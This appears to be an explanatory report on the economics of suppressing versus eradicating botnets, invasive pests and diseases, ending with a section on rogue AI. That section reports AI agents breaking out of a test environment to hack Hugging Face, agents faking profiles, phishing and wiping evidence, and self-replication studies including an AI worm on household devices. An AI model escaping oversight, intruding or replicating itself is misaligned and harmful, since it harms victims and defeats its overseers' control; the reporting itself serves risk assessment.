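| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Control | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Isolated, old instructions (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as clean only if no infection reappeared during the following three weeks. Email made no measurable difference. Isolation raised the share of clean customers by 18 percentage points, from 74% to 92%, but most infections would have disappeared without it. Because the groups were small, the true gain could be anywhere from a few points to more than 30.

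Mirai is unusually easy to remove because it normally stays in a device's temporary memory, which is cleared when the device restarts. About 37% of the infections in the control group vanished within an hour. But restarting does not fix the weak password that let Mirai in. When the team restarted seven infected devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, Mirai reinfected six of them, with average reinfection times ranging from 2 to 47 minutes.

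Customers' own devices did much better. Only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier group showed another infection during the next five months. Some had changed passwords, and about 40% of isolated customers mentioned disconnecting a device, which ends the infection but leaves them without a working camera or recorder. But the control group's devices also stayed clean for weeks, though their owners had received no instructions, and Çetin and colleagues say they cannot explain why.

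Isolation also disrupts customers. In the earlier group, 18 of the 97 said they could not work while quarantined, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Losing a customer costs a provider far more than a phone call, which helps explain why few providers use walled gardens.

### The workload each year

The number of infected machines on a given day says little about the work of a whole year. When the total is steady,

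new infections per year = machines infected at any time ÷ average length of an infection in years.

Anderson and colleagues assumed 50 million infected machines worldwide and an average infection of six months, which gives 100 million new infections a year. Faster cleaning reduces the number of machines infected at any moment, but it reduces new infections only if those machines would otherwise have infected others, or if owners also fix the weakness that let the infection in.

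Suppose a provider receives reports of 10,000 Mirai infections a year and isolates every affected customer. About half of those isolated in the study called the help desk, so the provider could expect 5,000 calls, costing $100,000 to $200,000 at the old price of $20–40 per call. After two weeks, about 800 customers would still have the infection. If reinfections continued at 5% every five months, roughly 1,100 of the customers who had cleaned their devices would be infected again within a year.

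Without isolation, about 2,600 customers would still have had Mirai after two weeks. Isolation cleared 1,800 of those connections, and the phone calls alone cost the provider $56 to $111 for each one. That is close to Clayton's figure of $70 for a technician, though the two figures cover different steps of the process. Persistent malware would probably cost more per machine, because owners could not remove it by unplugging the device.

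Conficker, by contrast, produces little work each year because few people act on the reports, but the sinkhole has to keep running for as long as the infections last. Incomplete detection also keeps the workload down. In the Mirai study, the reports that the provider used covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see on a typical day, so judging the size of the problem by the provider's workload would underestimate it.

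### Holding the domains after a takedown

When police or security companies take over a botnet's servers, the infected machines keep requesting instructions. Someone has to make sure that criminals cannot respond to those requests.

Conficker's developers deliberately made this work difficult. Each day the infected machines generated 250 new domain names and tried to contact them. The attackers needed to register only one of those names, so the defenders had to register or block them all. Two small errors in March 2009 let the attackers reach part of the botnet and install a new version, which generated 50,000 names a day. That is more than 18 million names a year, which would cost over $180 million at a typical retail price of $10 each. Defenders therefore depend on domain registries that can block names without selling them.

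The takedown of Avalanche needed similar upkeep. Avalanche was a network of servers that criminals used to control about 20 families of malware. Police and prosecutors from some 30 countries shut it down in November 2016, seizing, blocking or redirecting more than 800,000 domains. A year later Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that 55% of the originally infected computers were still infected. That implies a decline of 45% in the first year, only a little faster than Conficker's. The authorities extended the measures for another year.

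The work of clearing infected computers can depend on very little money. In early 2020 Shadowserver, which ran sinkholes for the Avalanche operation, lost the support of Cisco, the network equipment company that had long been its main funder. It said it needed $400,000 within weeks to move its data centre and about $1.7 million more to get through the year. Companies and foundations provided funding. The $2.1 million it needed was about a twentieth of the $40 million a year that Anderson and colleagues had estimated for clean-up by internet providers worldwide, yet many of those providers relied on Shadowserver's free reports to find infections.

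Asghari and colleagues recommend that anti-botnet programmes support sinkholes long term and perhaps pay for them. Conficker's sinkhole had repeated outages, one lasting several weeks. While defenders still hold the domains, an outage mainly spoils the data, but losing the domains could let criminals regain control of the machines.

Some upkeep is very cheap. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, paid $7 to take over an abandoned address that controlled a version of PlugX, spying malware that spreads on USB sticks. Between 90,000 and 100,000 infected internet addresses then contacted it every day. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court orders to make PlugX delete itself from about 4,258 American computers. Remote deletion avoids the help desk, but it works only on malware with a suitable delete command, and the legal and investigative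 work costs far more than taking over the address did.

Larger operations have also become a recurring expense. Operation Endgame, a campaign by European and North American police against the malware that criminals use to break into computers, had major rounds in May 2024, May 2025 and November 2025, the last of which took down more than 1,000 servers. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices. The infected devices still need cleaning after such operations. Police usually announce the number of servers, domains and arrests, but not how much the operation cost.

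### What criminals earn and defenders spend

A botnet often earns its owners far less than it costs everyone else. Anderson and colleagues report that the botnet behind a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. In proportion to its share of spam, the botnet would account for a third of that spending, or over 120 times what its owners earned.

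MIT Technology Review gives a similar account of Grum, a botnet that earned nearly $3 million a year and sent almost 20% of the world's spam. It cites an estimate that spam costs $20 billion a year in total, including filtering and storage. Grum's share of that would be about $4 billion, or more than 1,300 times its earnings. The two ratios differ mainly because estimates of spam's cost vary by a factor of up to 20.

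Neither ratio measures how much money a takedown would save. Email companies must run their filters as long as anyone sends spam, so removing one botnet saves much less than its share of the total. The filters are also partly why spammers earn so little. Some botnets have earned far more. A criminal ring that used Conficker to sell fake antivirus software took in $72 million, and US prosecutors said in 2025 that the people behind Anyproxy and 5socks had made over $46 million by selling access to infected routers.

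Reinfection is cheap as well. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Wondracek and colleagues of criminals who charged $130 to install malware on 1,000 American computers, or 13 cents each. A professional clean-up cost more than 500 times as much. Anderson and colleagues also cite another research team's warning that there is little point in cleaning up a botnet if its owner can rebuild it at such prices. Cleaning a computer can still protect the person who owns it from fraud, but it won't defeat the criminals' business unless computers also become harder to infect.

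Most of the money goes on defences and on users' own clean-up. Anderson and colleagues estimated these yearly costs of botnets and similar criminal infrastructure worldwide. They scaled up British figures for the two kinds of clean-up and made worldwide estimates for the rest:

| Cost | Estimate for about 2010–2012 |
|---|---|
| Clean-up by users | $10 billion |
| Companies' general defences | $10 billion |
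| Antivirus software | $3.4 billion |
| Writing software patches | $1 billion |
| Police | $400 million |
| Clean-up by internet providers | $40 million |

The researchers chose not to add up their estimates because the roughest ones would dominate the total, but the differences between them are large enough to be informative. Users spent 250 times as much on clean-up as internet providers did, though only the providers can identify most infected customers. The patching figure covers only software companies' work. Installing patches costs more, and Google lost over $1 million in working time whenever an update made its staff restart their computers.

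Seven years later, most of the same researchers updated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Phones had replaced many PCs and companies had moved their systems to the cloud, but the overall pattern of costs was the same. New computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the infrastructure that supports them and payment fraud cost tens of dollars. In a presentation of both studies, Clayton (2020) rounded this to 10 cents of cybercrime and about $100 of defence per person. The 2019 paper's smaller gap is safer to quote, because the defence spending also protects against payment fraud, which costs people much more than 10 cents.

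Both studies conclude that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. The case is strongest where a few gangs cause most of the harm. But arrests do not remove malware from computers that are already infected. After police arrested several people linked to Conficker's fake antivirus business in 2011, infections kept falling at roughly the same pace as before.

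### Worldwide security spending

Total security spending is now many times larger than any of these estimates. Gartner, a market research company, forecast in July 2025 that organisations would spend $213 billion on information security that year and $240 billion in 2026, or about $29 per person worldwide. Such forecasts deserve some caution, because in 2019 Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* reported estimates that the market would exceed $300 billion by 2024, but Gartner later put that year's spending at $193 billion.

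The $240 billion is at best a loose upper bound on what organisations pay to suppress botnets. It includes spending on products and services against every kind of threat, including espionage, dishonest employees and accidental leaks. Companies would still need passwords, access controls and backups if every botnet disappeared. Many purchases protect against several threats at once, so even the buyers could not say how much of the money goes on botnets.

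This figure omits much of the work of remediation, including households' repair bills and lost time, police investigations, and the salaries of many companies' own security staff. It also omits fraud and other residual damage, so it is not an upper bound on the cost to society.

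## When is it cheaper to eradicate once than to suppress forever?

Suppressing an invader or a disease usually costs less this year than removing it, but the payments never end. Two short calculations help in choosing between them. One gives the cheapest level at which to hold a population that will stay, and the other gives the most worth spending on an attempt to remove it. Economists have built more detailed versions of both for invasive species, polio and malaria, and some of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

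### The cheapest level to tolerate

Suppose that holding a population at N costs a/N a year, so that halving the population doubles the cost of control. The survivors do damage worth bN. The yearly bill is then

a/N + bN.

Reducing N by one unit adds about a/N² to control spending and saves b in damage. A further reduction pays as long as the saving is larger, so the cheapest level is where the two are equal:

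a/N² = b, which gives N = √(a/b).

At the cheapest level, control and damage each cost √(ab). With a = 400, b = 1 and amounts in millions of dollars, that level is 20.

| Population (N) | Control | Damage | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $80 million | $5 million | $85 million |
| 10 | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| 20 | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 40 | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |
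| 80 | $5 million | $80 million | $85 million |

The total cost changes slowly near its lowest point. A manager who holds the population at half or double the ideal level pays only a quarter more, so rough estimates of a and b are often good enough. Better methods lower the ideal level. If a new poison cuts a to 100, the ideal N falls to 10 and the total cost to $20 million.

Control spending equals damage at the cheapest level only because this example uses the curve a/N for control cost. If the curve were a/N², damage at that level would be twice control spending. *Economics of invasive species policy and management* (Epanchin-Niell, 2017) gives the general rule that spending should continue until the last dollar of control prevents one dollar of damage.

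The best budget for sea lamprey control depends heavily on the choice of curve. Control costs about $31 million a year, and the surviving lampreys destroy fish worth perhaps $100 million. On the a/N curve, the combined cost of control and damage is lowest when each is about $56 million. But if control costs rise more steeply than the curve assumes, or the fish are worth less, the present budget could be about right.

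### Why the last ones cost so much

Once a population is small, most of the work is searching. If a crew finds 1% of the remaining animals each day, it needs about 69 days to halve the population, whatever its size. Going from 1,000 animals to 500 therefore costs the same as going from two to one, which makes the last step 500 times as expensive per animal.

This crew's yearly costs follow the a/N curve only if new animals keep arriving from elsewhere. To offset 100 arrivals a year, the crew has to work ten days if the population is 1,000 and 100 days if it is 100. If the new animals are born locally, a population of 100 produces a tenth as many young as one of 1,000, but each animal takes ten times as long to find, so the crew works the same number of days at either level. Holding the population low then costs no more than holding it high and reduces the damage, so the manager should keep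 reducing it towards zero. In this simple model, tolerating an invader makes sense only when new animals keep arriving from outside.

Real cost curves are less regular. *Using remote sensing data within an optimal spatiotemporal model*, a study of the invasive tree *Ailanthus altissima* in an Italian national park, assumes that removals rise with the number of trees when trees are scarce, but level off where they are dense because a crew can cut only so many in a day. The removal method can also change with density. According to *Costs in conservation*, people may have to search on foot for a weed that covers less than 1% of an area, while a helicopter can spray one that covers more than half.

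Some methods work better as the target becomes rarer. In the *sterile insect technique*, a factory breeds flies and sterilises them with radiation, and aircraft release them over the infested area. Wild females that mate with sterile males lay eggs that never hatch. Suppose there are nine sterile males for every wild one and females choose between them at random, so that one mating in ten is fertile. A population that would otherwise grow fivefold each generation halves. If the factory releases the same number again, there are 18 sterile males for each wild one, and the population falls by about three-quarters. The last flies are the cheapest to remove, provided the releases reach them.

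### When an attempt pays

An eradication attempt costs E and succeeds with probability p. Without it, society pays C for control and bears residual damage D every year. After a success it pays only S, for surveillance. At a discount rate r, the present value of suppression forever is (C + D)/r. The expected cost of making the attempt is

E + p × S/r + (1 − p) × (C + D)/r.

This is less than (C + D)/r if

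E < p(C + D − S)/r.

If p is 0.5, C is $20 million, D is $30 million and S is $5 million, an attempt at eradication has an even chance of saving $45 million a year. It is worth spending up to $750 million on the attempt at a discount rate of 3%, but only up to about $321 million at 7%. An attempt costing $500 million is worthwhile if the rate is below 4.5%. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the pest could therefore disagree about whether to eradicate it if they use different discount rates. A high rate favours suppression because eradication has to be paid for now, while most of its savings come decades later.

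The rule assumes that the result is known at once, that success lasts forever and that failure leaves everything as it was. It also assumes that the yearly amounts stay constant after inflation, and that whoever pays for the attempt cares about all the savings. The table shows how the limit on E changes when some of these assumptions fail.

| Case | r = 2% | r = 3% | r = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | $1,125 million | $750 million | $321 million |
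| Savings start ten years later | $923 million | $558 million | $163 million |
| Each year, a 2% chance that the invader returns for good | $563 million | $450 million | $250 million |
| Payer ignores damage to others | $375 million | $250 million | $107 million |

In the third case, the chance of return raises the discount rate from r to r + 0.02. This weakens the case for eradication most when the discount rate is low, because distant savings would otherwise count for so much. In the last case, an agency that looks only at its own budget would reject many attempts that are worthwhile for society.

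The rule also doesn't count money already spent. If an attempt costing $700 million fails, another on the same terms still passes the test at 3%. A programme can pass every time and cost several times the original limit in total. Repeated failure should lower the estimate of p, but the people who estimate it often run the programme.

### What models of invasive species add

In *Controlling Established Invaders*, Epanchin-Niell and Hastings (2010) review studies of this choice instead of building one model, so they give no single threshold. They conclude that the best objective is to minimise the total of control costs and damage, as in the calculation of the tolerated level, but that uncertainty about both makes this difficult. Even the simple question of whether to attack the centre of an invasion or its outlying patches has no general answer.

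In her 2017 review, Epanchin-Niell reports that eradication is most likely to be the cheapest choice when an invasion is small at discovery and unlikely to return. As the invaded area grows, the best policy shifts to slowing the spread and eventually to giving up. This fits the rule, because a larger area raises E and usually lowers p.

She also discusses studies of waiting to see how harmful a new species is before acting. If officials can cancel a control programme later and recover part of its cost, waiting is hard to justify unless the species spreads slowly and predictably. Most of these results come from theory or from models of particular invasions, so they are more useful for choosing between options than for estimating what an option will cost.

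### Diseases and the weakest country

Barrett and Hoel (2007) found in *Optimal Disease Eradication* that when eradication is feasible, the cheapest policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never keeping a high rate forever.

If each case of a disease causes five others in an unprotected population, the disease dies out once more than 80% of people are protected. Protecting 78% forever costs nearly as much each year as protecting 82%, but the second programme can eventually stop. By commonly cited figures, the campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million and has saved more than $1 billion a year since. At a discount rate of 3%, it would have been worth trying even with a 1% chance of success.

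The example assumes that vaccinators can reach people equally well everywhere. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, points out that eradication depends on the place with the least favourable conditions, and suggested that for polio this might be the Nigerian state of Kano. Nigeria has since stopped transmission of wild polio, and the virus now persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Experts in 2004 could see that the last place would be difficult, but they could not reliably predict which place it would be.

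Eradication is a global public good, because every country benefits from it whether or not it helped to pay. In a separate game-theory model, *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett found that countries may fail to eradicate a disease even when the worldwide benefits exceed the costs. Suppose the last infected country would have to spend $100 million to gain $20 million, while the rest of the world would gain $500 million. The other countries would have to pay most of the bill, and each would prefer that another did. Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi reviewed three decades of economic studies in *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (2015) and concluded that eradication is a good investment for some diseases, but that national incentives do not always match the global interest.

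### Polio

By 2007 some critics wanted to abandon polio eradication and settle for control. Thompson and Tebbens (2007) responded in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* by modelling transmission in the areas of India that still had polio and comparing policies for low-income countries over 20 years. They estimated that routine vaccination alone would cost more than $3.5 billion in present value and leave about 200,000 people paralysed every year. Holding cases to about 1,500 a year would cost about $10 billion. In their model, eradication led to fewer cases and lower total costs than control, even if completing it cost several billion dollars more.

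The comparison assumed that eradication was technically achievable, which amounts to setting p close to 1. Thompson and Tebbens also warned that wavering commitment would lead to failure and higher costs. They may well be right, but this warning makes the forecast hard to test, because supporters can blame any missed date on a lack of commitment.

The polio eradication programme has missed several target dates, the first of which was 2000, according to Arab News' *Ending polio still possible as funding cut by 30 percent* (2025). In 2022 it was aiming for 2026, but had raised only $2.6 billion for a five-year plan that needed nearly twice as much, according to TRT World's *WHO gets pledges worth $2.6B in global push to wipe out polio*. Two years later it accepted that eradication would take longer and cost more. Its 2026 budget was then cut by 30%, mainly because the United States and other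 rich countries reduced their aid, and Arab News reported a funding gap of $1.7 billion up to 2029.

The virus is still circulating. *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) reports 42 wild polio cases in Afghanistan and seven in Pakistan by late October 2026, compared with 21 and 31 in all of 2025. The total has barely changed, though it is far below the 350,000 cases of 1988. Vaccine-derived polio, which arises when the weakened virus in the oral vaccine spreads and mutates among unvaccinated people, caused another 149 cases in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

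Delay alone has removed much of eradication's expected value. Valued in 2000, savings that begin in 2029 are worth 42% as much as savings that begin in 2000 at a discount rate of 3%, and 14% as much at 7%. Published estimates of the benefit have also fallen. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* cites an early estimate of $40–50 billion in net benefits for 2010–2029, in 2002 dollars, and a 2015 estimate of about $16 billion for 2013–2052, in 2013 dollars. The estimates cover different periods and compare different policies, so only part of the fall is a correction to the earlier estimate.

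In the model, permanent control that holds cases near 1,500 a year costs $10 billion, or about $670 million a year before inflation when spread over 20 years at 3%. The 2022 plan called for about $1 billion a year, so the world has been paying roughly the model's cost for good permanent control. In return it has had far fewer than 1,500 cases a year, but it still has to keep paying.

Polio would still cost money after the last wild case. *An economic analysis of poliovirus risk management policy options for 2013–2052* (Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues, 2015) found that continuing to use the oral vaccine would lead to high costs, many cases or both, while withdrawing it would carry a high probability of at least one outbreak. A 2006 study estimated the cost of polio surveillance (S in the rule) at about $125 million a year. If that continued forever, its present value at a 3% discount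 rate would be about $4.2 billion.

### Malaria and river blindness

The budget case for eliminating malaria from a single country is weaker, because the mosquitoes remain and travellers keep bringing the parasite back. Sabot and colleagues (2010), in *Costs and financial feasibility of malaria elimination*, compared elimination with effective control at five sites over 50 years. Under their main assumptions, elimination saved money at only one site. The probability that it would save money ranged from 0% to 42%.

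They counted only financial savings, as in the last row of the table above, and concluded that elimination might still be worthwhile for its other benefits. Two of their sites were Chinese provinces, and WHO certified China as malaria-free in 2021. Elimination was therefore possible there, but it may not have been cheaper than control, because China still has to look for imported cases.

In *The economics of malaria control and elimination*, Shretta, Avanceña and Hatefi (2016) found a median cost to health systems of $2.21 per person for control and $3.00 for elimination. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so the difference could just reflect which countries researchers studied. *Investment case for malaria elimination in South Africa* projected that costs would fall only slightly after elimination, because surveillance and programme management would continue. In the rule, S would then be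 nearly as large as C, and the case for attempting elimination would depend on the illness it prevents.

Forecasts of elimination also assumed funding that never came. *Malaria elimination transmission and costing in the Asia-Pacific* estimated that eliminating malaria from 22 countries would cost $29 billion over 2017–2030, with a peak of $4.29 billion in 2020, which is more than the world spent on malaria in 2024.

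River blindness, a parasitic disease spread by blackflies, shows how the answer can depend on whose costs count. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* put the economic costs in Africa for 2013–2045 at $3.7 billion for control, $2.2 billion for elimination and $2.1 billion for eradication. These costs consist of donated drugs and volunteers' unpaid time. The study reports that they are six times the financial costs under control and three times under elimination, which implies financial costs of roughly $0.6 billion for control and $0.7 billion for elimination. A donor considering only its own budget would choose control, although elimination saves the drug company and the volunteers $1.5 billion.

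### Eradicating up to a line

Governments can also clear part of a pest's range and then pay to keep it from coming back. The cost of clearing depends mainly on area and the cost of a barrier mainly on length, so it makes sense to push the pest back to a narrow place and maintain a barrier there.

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals. The United States and its neighbours used sterile flies to eradicate it from the southern United States, then Mexico and most of Central America. They stopped at the Darién Gap in eastern Panama because the fly was still established across much of South America. At the Darién, 20 million sterile flies a week were enough, whereas the earlier campaigns had needed up to 500 million.

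The barrier was cheap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), the US agriculture department has spent about $20 million a year on it since 2012, down from about $28 million before. The United States pays 90% of the cost and Panama the rest. Newsroom Panama's *The United States Releases Millions of Flies over Panama Every Week* puts the figure at $15 million, but the $20 million comes from the department's own accounts. In 2025 the department estimated that the barrier saved the US cattle industry $2.3 billion a year, or $115 for every dollar spent. The department has an interest in a high estimate, but even if the true savings were a twentieth of that, they would be more than five times the cost.

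In early 2023 the flies got through, and annual detections in Panama rose from around 25 to more than 6,500. No government has officially explained the failure. The number of cattle in the Darién had doubled since 2006, and some supplies for the fly factory had become scarcer and worse. Entomologists quoted in FactCheck.org's *Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026) suspect that the factory's old strain of flies had stopped competing well for mates. Inflation had also cut the purchasing power of the flat $20 million by about a fifth between 2012 and 2022.

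APHIS, the department's animal health agency, described the Panama plant as able to increase production from 20 million flies a week to 100 million in an outbreak. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) reports that the increase took 19 months. By then the fly had reached southern Mexico, and 100 million a week was no longer enough.

From October 2023 to May 2026 the department committed almost $1 billion of emergency money.

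| Emergency commitments | $ million |
|---|---|
| Building a sterile fly plant in Texas | 726.4 |
| Producing and releasing sterile flies | 162.2 |
| Surveillance, control and outreach abroad | 47.4 |
| Fly facilities in Mexico | 35.2 |
| Texas release centre, research and administration | 28.0 |
| Total | 999.2 |

That would have funded the old barrier for 50 years. Keeping its budget at $28 million would have cost only $88 million more over the 11 years to 2022. Nobody knows whether the extra money would have prevented the breach, especially if the strain of flies was the problem, but it could have paid for more surveillance or a second factory on standby.

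An adviser to the agriculture secretary said in September that finishing the Texas plant by April 2027 would cost another $250 million, though some of this may already be in the table. The total excludes what ranchers spend on inspections and drugs, and the cost of closing the border to Mexican cattle for more than 15 months. Mexico had been sending about 1.25 million animals a year, over 60% of US cattle imports.

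The first US case of this outbreak was in a Texas calf in June 2026. Case numbers stayed low over the summer, which officials took as a sign of success, but an entomologist told Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) that the heat had probably held the flies back. In November alone there were more than 90 infestations, and the fly had spread through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona almost to California. The two working factories together produce 150 to 200 million flies a week. Reuters reports that Mexico has had about 51,000 confirmed cases, and that some experts think it could take a decade to push the fly back to Panama.

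A barrier's yearly cost should therefore include the risk of a breach. If a breach happens every 20 years and costs the US government $1 billion, it adds $50 million a year to the $20 million for sterile flies. Even at $70 million, the barrier is far cheaper than living with the fly. Brahman Journal's *New World Screwworm Facts* cites an estimate that an outbreak on the scale of the one in 1976 would cost Texas producers $732 million a year and the state's economy $1.8 billion.

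Whether restoring the barrier now is worthwhile can depend on the discount rate. The old barrier cost roughly $1 million a year for every million flies released a week, so releasing 500 million a week would cost about $500 million a year. The present value of the cost of a ten-year campaign would be about $4.3 billion at a 3% discount rate and $3.5 billion at 7%. Suppose the campaign has an even chance of success and any savings begin after ten years. Counting only Texas producers' losses, it would then be worth at most about $8.2 billion at 3% and $2.4 billion at 7%, which exceeds the cost only at the lower rate. If the loss to the Texas economy is $1.8 billion a year, the campaign is worth more than it costs at both rates.

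## What is known about the cost of dealing with rogue AI?

Nobody has yet had to pay to suppress rogue AI, because no self-sustaining population of it is publicly known. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reported that two researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote on 12 October 2026 that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Seven weeks later, *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorted the year's headlines about escaped AI into a break-out from a test environment, a set of misconfigured tests, a security weakness involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study. None of the four is an AI system that supports itself on computers it has rented or taken over.

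### Break-ins and escapes

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four kinds that people often confuse. An AI system can break into other people's computers, break out of the environment where its developer runs it, escape completely, or infiltrate an organisation from inside. The first two have happened, and Sourbut calls the other two hypothetical but perhaps close to happening.

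The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 combined the first two. OpenAI was testing *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in an environment without direct internet access. The agents found a way out and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the agents took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour.

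Throughout the attack, the agents' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain other hardware, so OpenAI could have stopped them by switching off its own machines. The newsletter also cites Dawn Song, an AI safety researcher, and her co-authors, who expect an AI system that no one can switch off to choose its own actions, pay for its own computing, move between providers and adapt its tools to new conditions. The Hugging Face agents did adapt, for instance by improvising a communication channel from public file-sharing sites, but they did not rent computers or move to another provider.

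An attack from a known data centre ends when the owner stops the machines, and most of the remaining costs are one-off. The victim has to find out what the intruders did, replace stolen passwords and fix the security weaknesses they used. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face appears to have published what its response cost. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intrusion, and such defences are a recurring expense.

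Fortune (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* adds that an Anthropic model in those tests sent phishing emails and impersonated real people. Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* reports that Anthropic's agents hacked four companies in 2026 and Google's hacked three, while OpenAI's also got into government sites.

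The same article cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. If checking one incident took an hour and cost $100, checking 20,000 would cost $2 million. Many are probably trivial, but someone has to check each one to find out. This is the closest thing so far to a recurring surveillance cost for rogue AI, and it will continue as long as companies run agents that can misbehave.

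### Tests of self-replication

Rogue AI could impose a permanent cost only if it can copy itself to new computers and keep running there. In an older round of tests, described in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, seven leading models could not perform every step this requires. They did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's sign-up pages, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep their access. The institute cautions that a model that passes each step separately might still fail to complete the whole sequence.

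Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports stronger results from a later laboratory experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Within 12 months, the success rate for the complete self-replication process rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Experts told Live Science that it was too soon to panic.

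In a separate project, researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions built a prototype virus that uses the graphics processors of infected computers to run its own AI model, which works out how to infect more. In *Import AI 467*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here". His wording is stronger than that of his company's own researchers. The laboratory prototype shows that the method can work, but it created no cleanup costs to measure.

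Anthropic's October study asked whether AI could spread through cheap household devices, without a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the researchers tested the parts of this process separately. A small model set up the software for running an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. The team also ran a larger model across 15 off-brand television boxes costing about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, or about 34,000 a day.

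The researchers tested the copying step on eight simulated devices with an entry point left open on purpose. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, not itself, on each device it reached, because it takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the devices. None of the other openly available models the team tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

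The models that can manage the whole process are therefore still too big for household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic projects that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. NDTV calls this a rough projection, and the tests behind it left out some of the security that real devices have.

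### What a household botnet would be worth

Volny's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech article, reports Anthropic's estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, one of those police acted against in March 2026, could run about 133,000 copies of a model. At 15 boxes per copy, that is about 2 million boxes. Anthropic estimates their combined computing power at no more than that of about 40 Nvidia H100s, the processors used in AI data centres.

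Renting 40 such processors for a year at an assumed $2.50 an hour would cost about $876,000. An attacker with money would get the same computing power far more easily from a cloud company. The botnet's advantage is that no single company can switch it off, which would also make it expensive to suppress.

The cost of control depends more on speed than on computing power. Setting up the larger model took between 71 and 150 hours, and Anthropic's researchers expect the number of copies to take days to double. They suggest that internet providers quarantine infected homes, citing the results of the Mirai trial.

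Suppose the number of copies would double every four days if nobody removed any, so that it would grow about elevenfold in 14 days. If every copy has the same chance of removal each day, then after 14 days

population relative to the start = share of infections that last 14 days × 2^(14/doubling time).

At the trial's rates, 8% of infections last that long with isolation, and the population shrinks to about nine-tenths of its starting size. Without notification, 26% last that long and the population almost triples. If copies doubled every three days, the population would double in two weeks even with isolation.

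These results probably overstate how well defenders would do. The trial was small, Mirai is unusually easy to remove, and the provider's reports missed most infections. Anthropic's researchers add that an AI worm, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to enter devices it had not encountered before. They therefore recommend making devices harder to infect, for instance with better default passwords, but also preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". That amounts to a forecast of permanent suppression, but NDTV's account of it includes no cost estimate.

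### Amodei's warning

*Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), an Associated Press report in Business Standard, describes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. He also warned that a botnet of AI agents could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without safeguards.

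The AP's account includes no calculation behind the figure. Amodei pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which is good evidence that AI agents can break into a well-known technology company, but it is little help in estimating the size of the damage because there is no published loss to start from. The AP adds the example of the faulty software update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024. That was an accident with one known cause that engineers could fix, which makes it a different problem from an opponent that keeps coming back.

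A cost in the billions would be in line with that of ordinary malware, since Anderson and colleagues estimate that users' clean-up alone costs roughly $10 billion a year. Sourbut writes that cybercrime and other break-ins cause trillions of dollars of damage a year, which he calls largely manageable. If the total were only $1 trillion, an AI botnet that did $5 billion of damage would add 0.5 per cent.

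The warning also covers only damage, which is one part of the yearly cost. The AP does not report whether the billions would come from a single attack or recur every year, or how much anyone would spend to prevent them. The warning therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of suppression.

### Lax security

Several specialists think the companies are more to blame for the incidents of 2026 than their models are. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told the AP that the security of the test environments was "extremely lax" and that the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. In many of the other cases, testers gave models access to the internet, which Mint's reporters describe as a surprising lapse.

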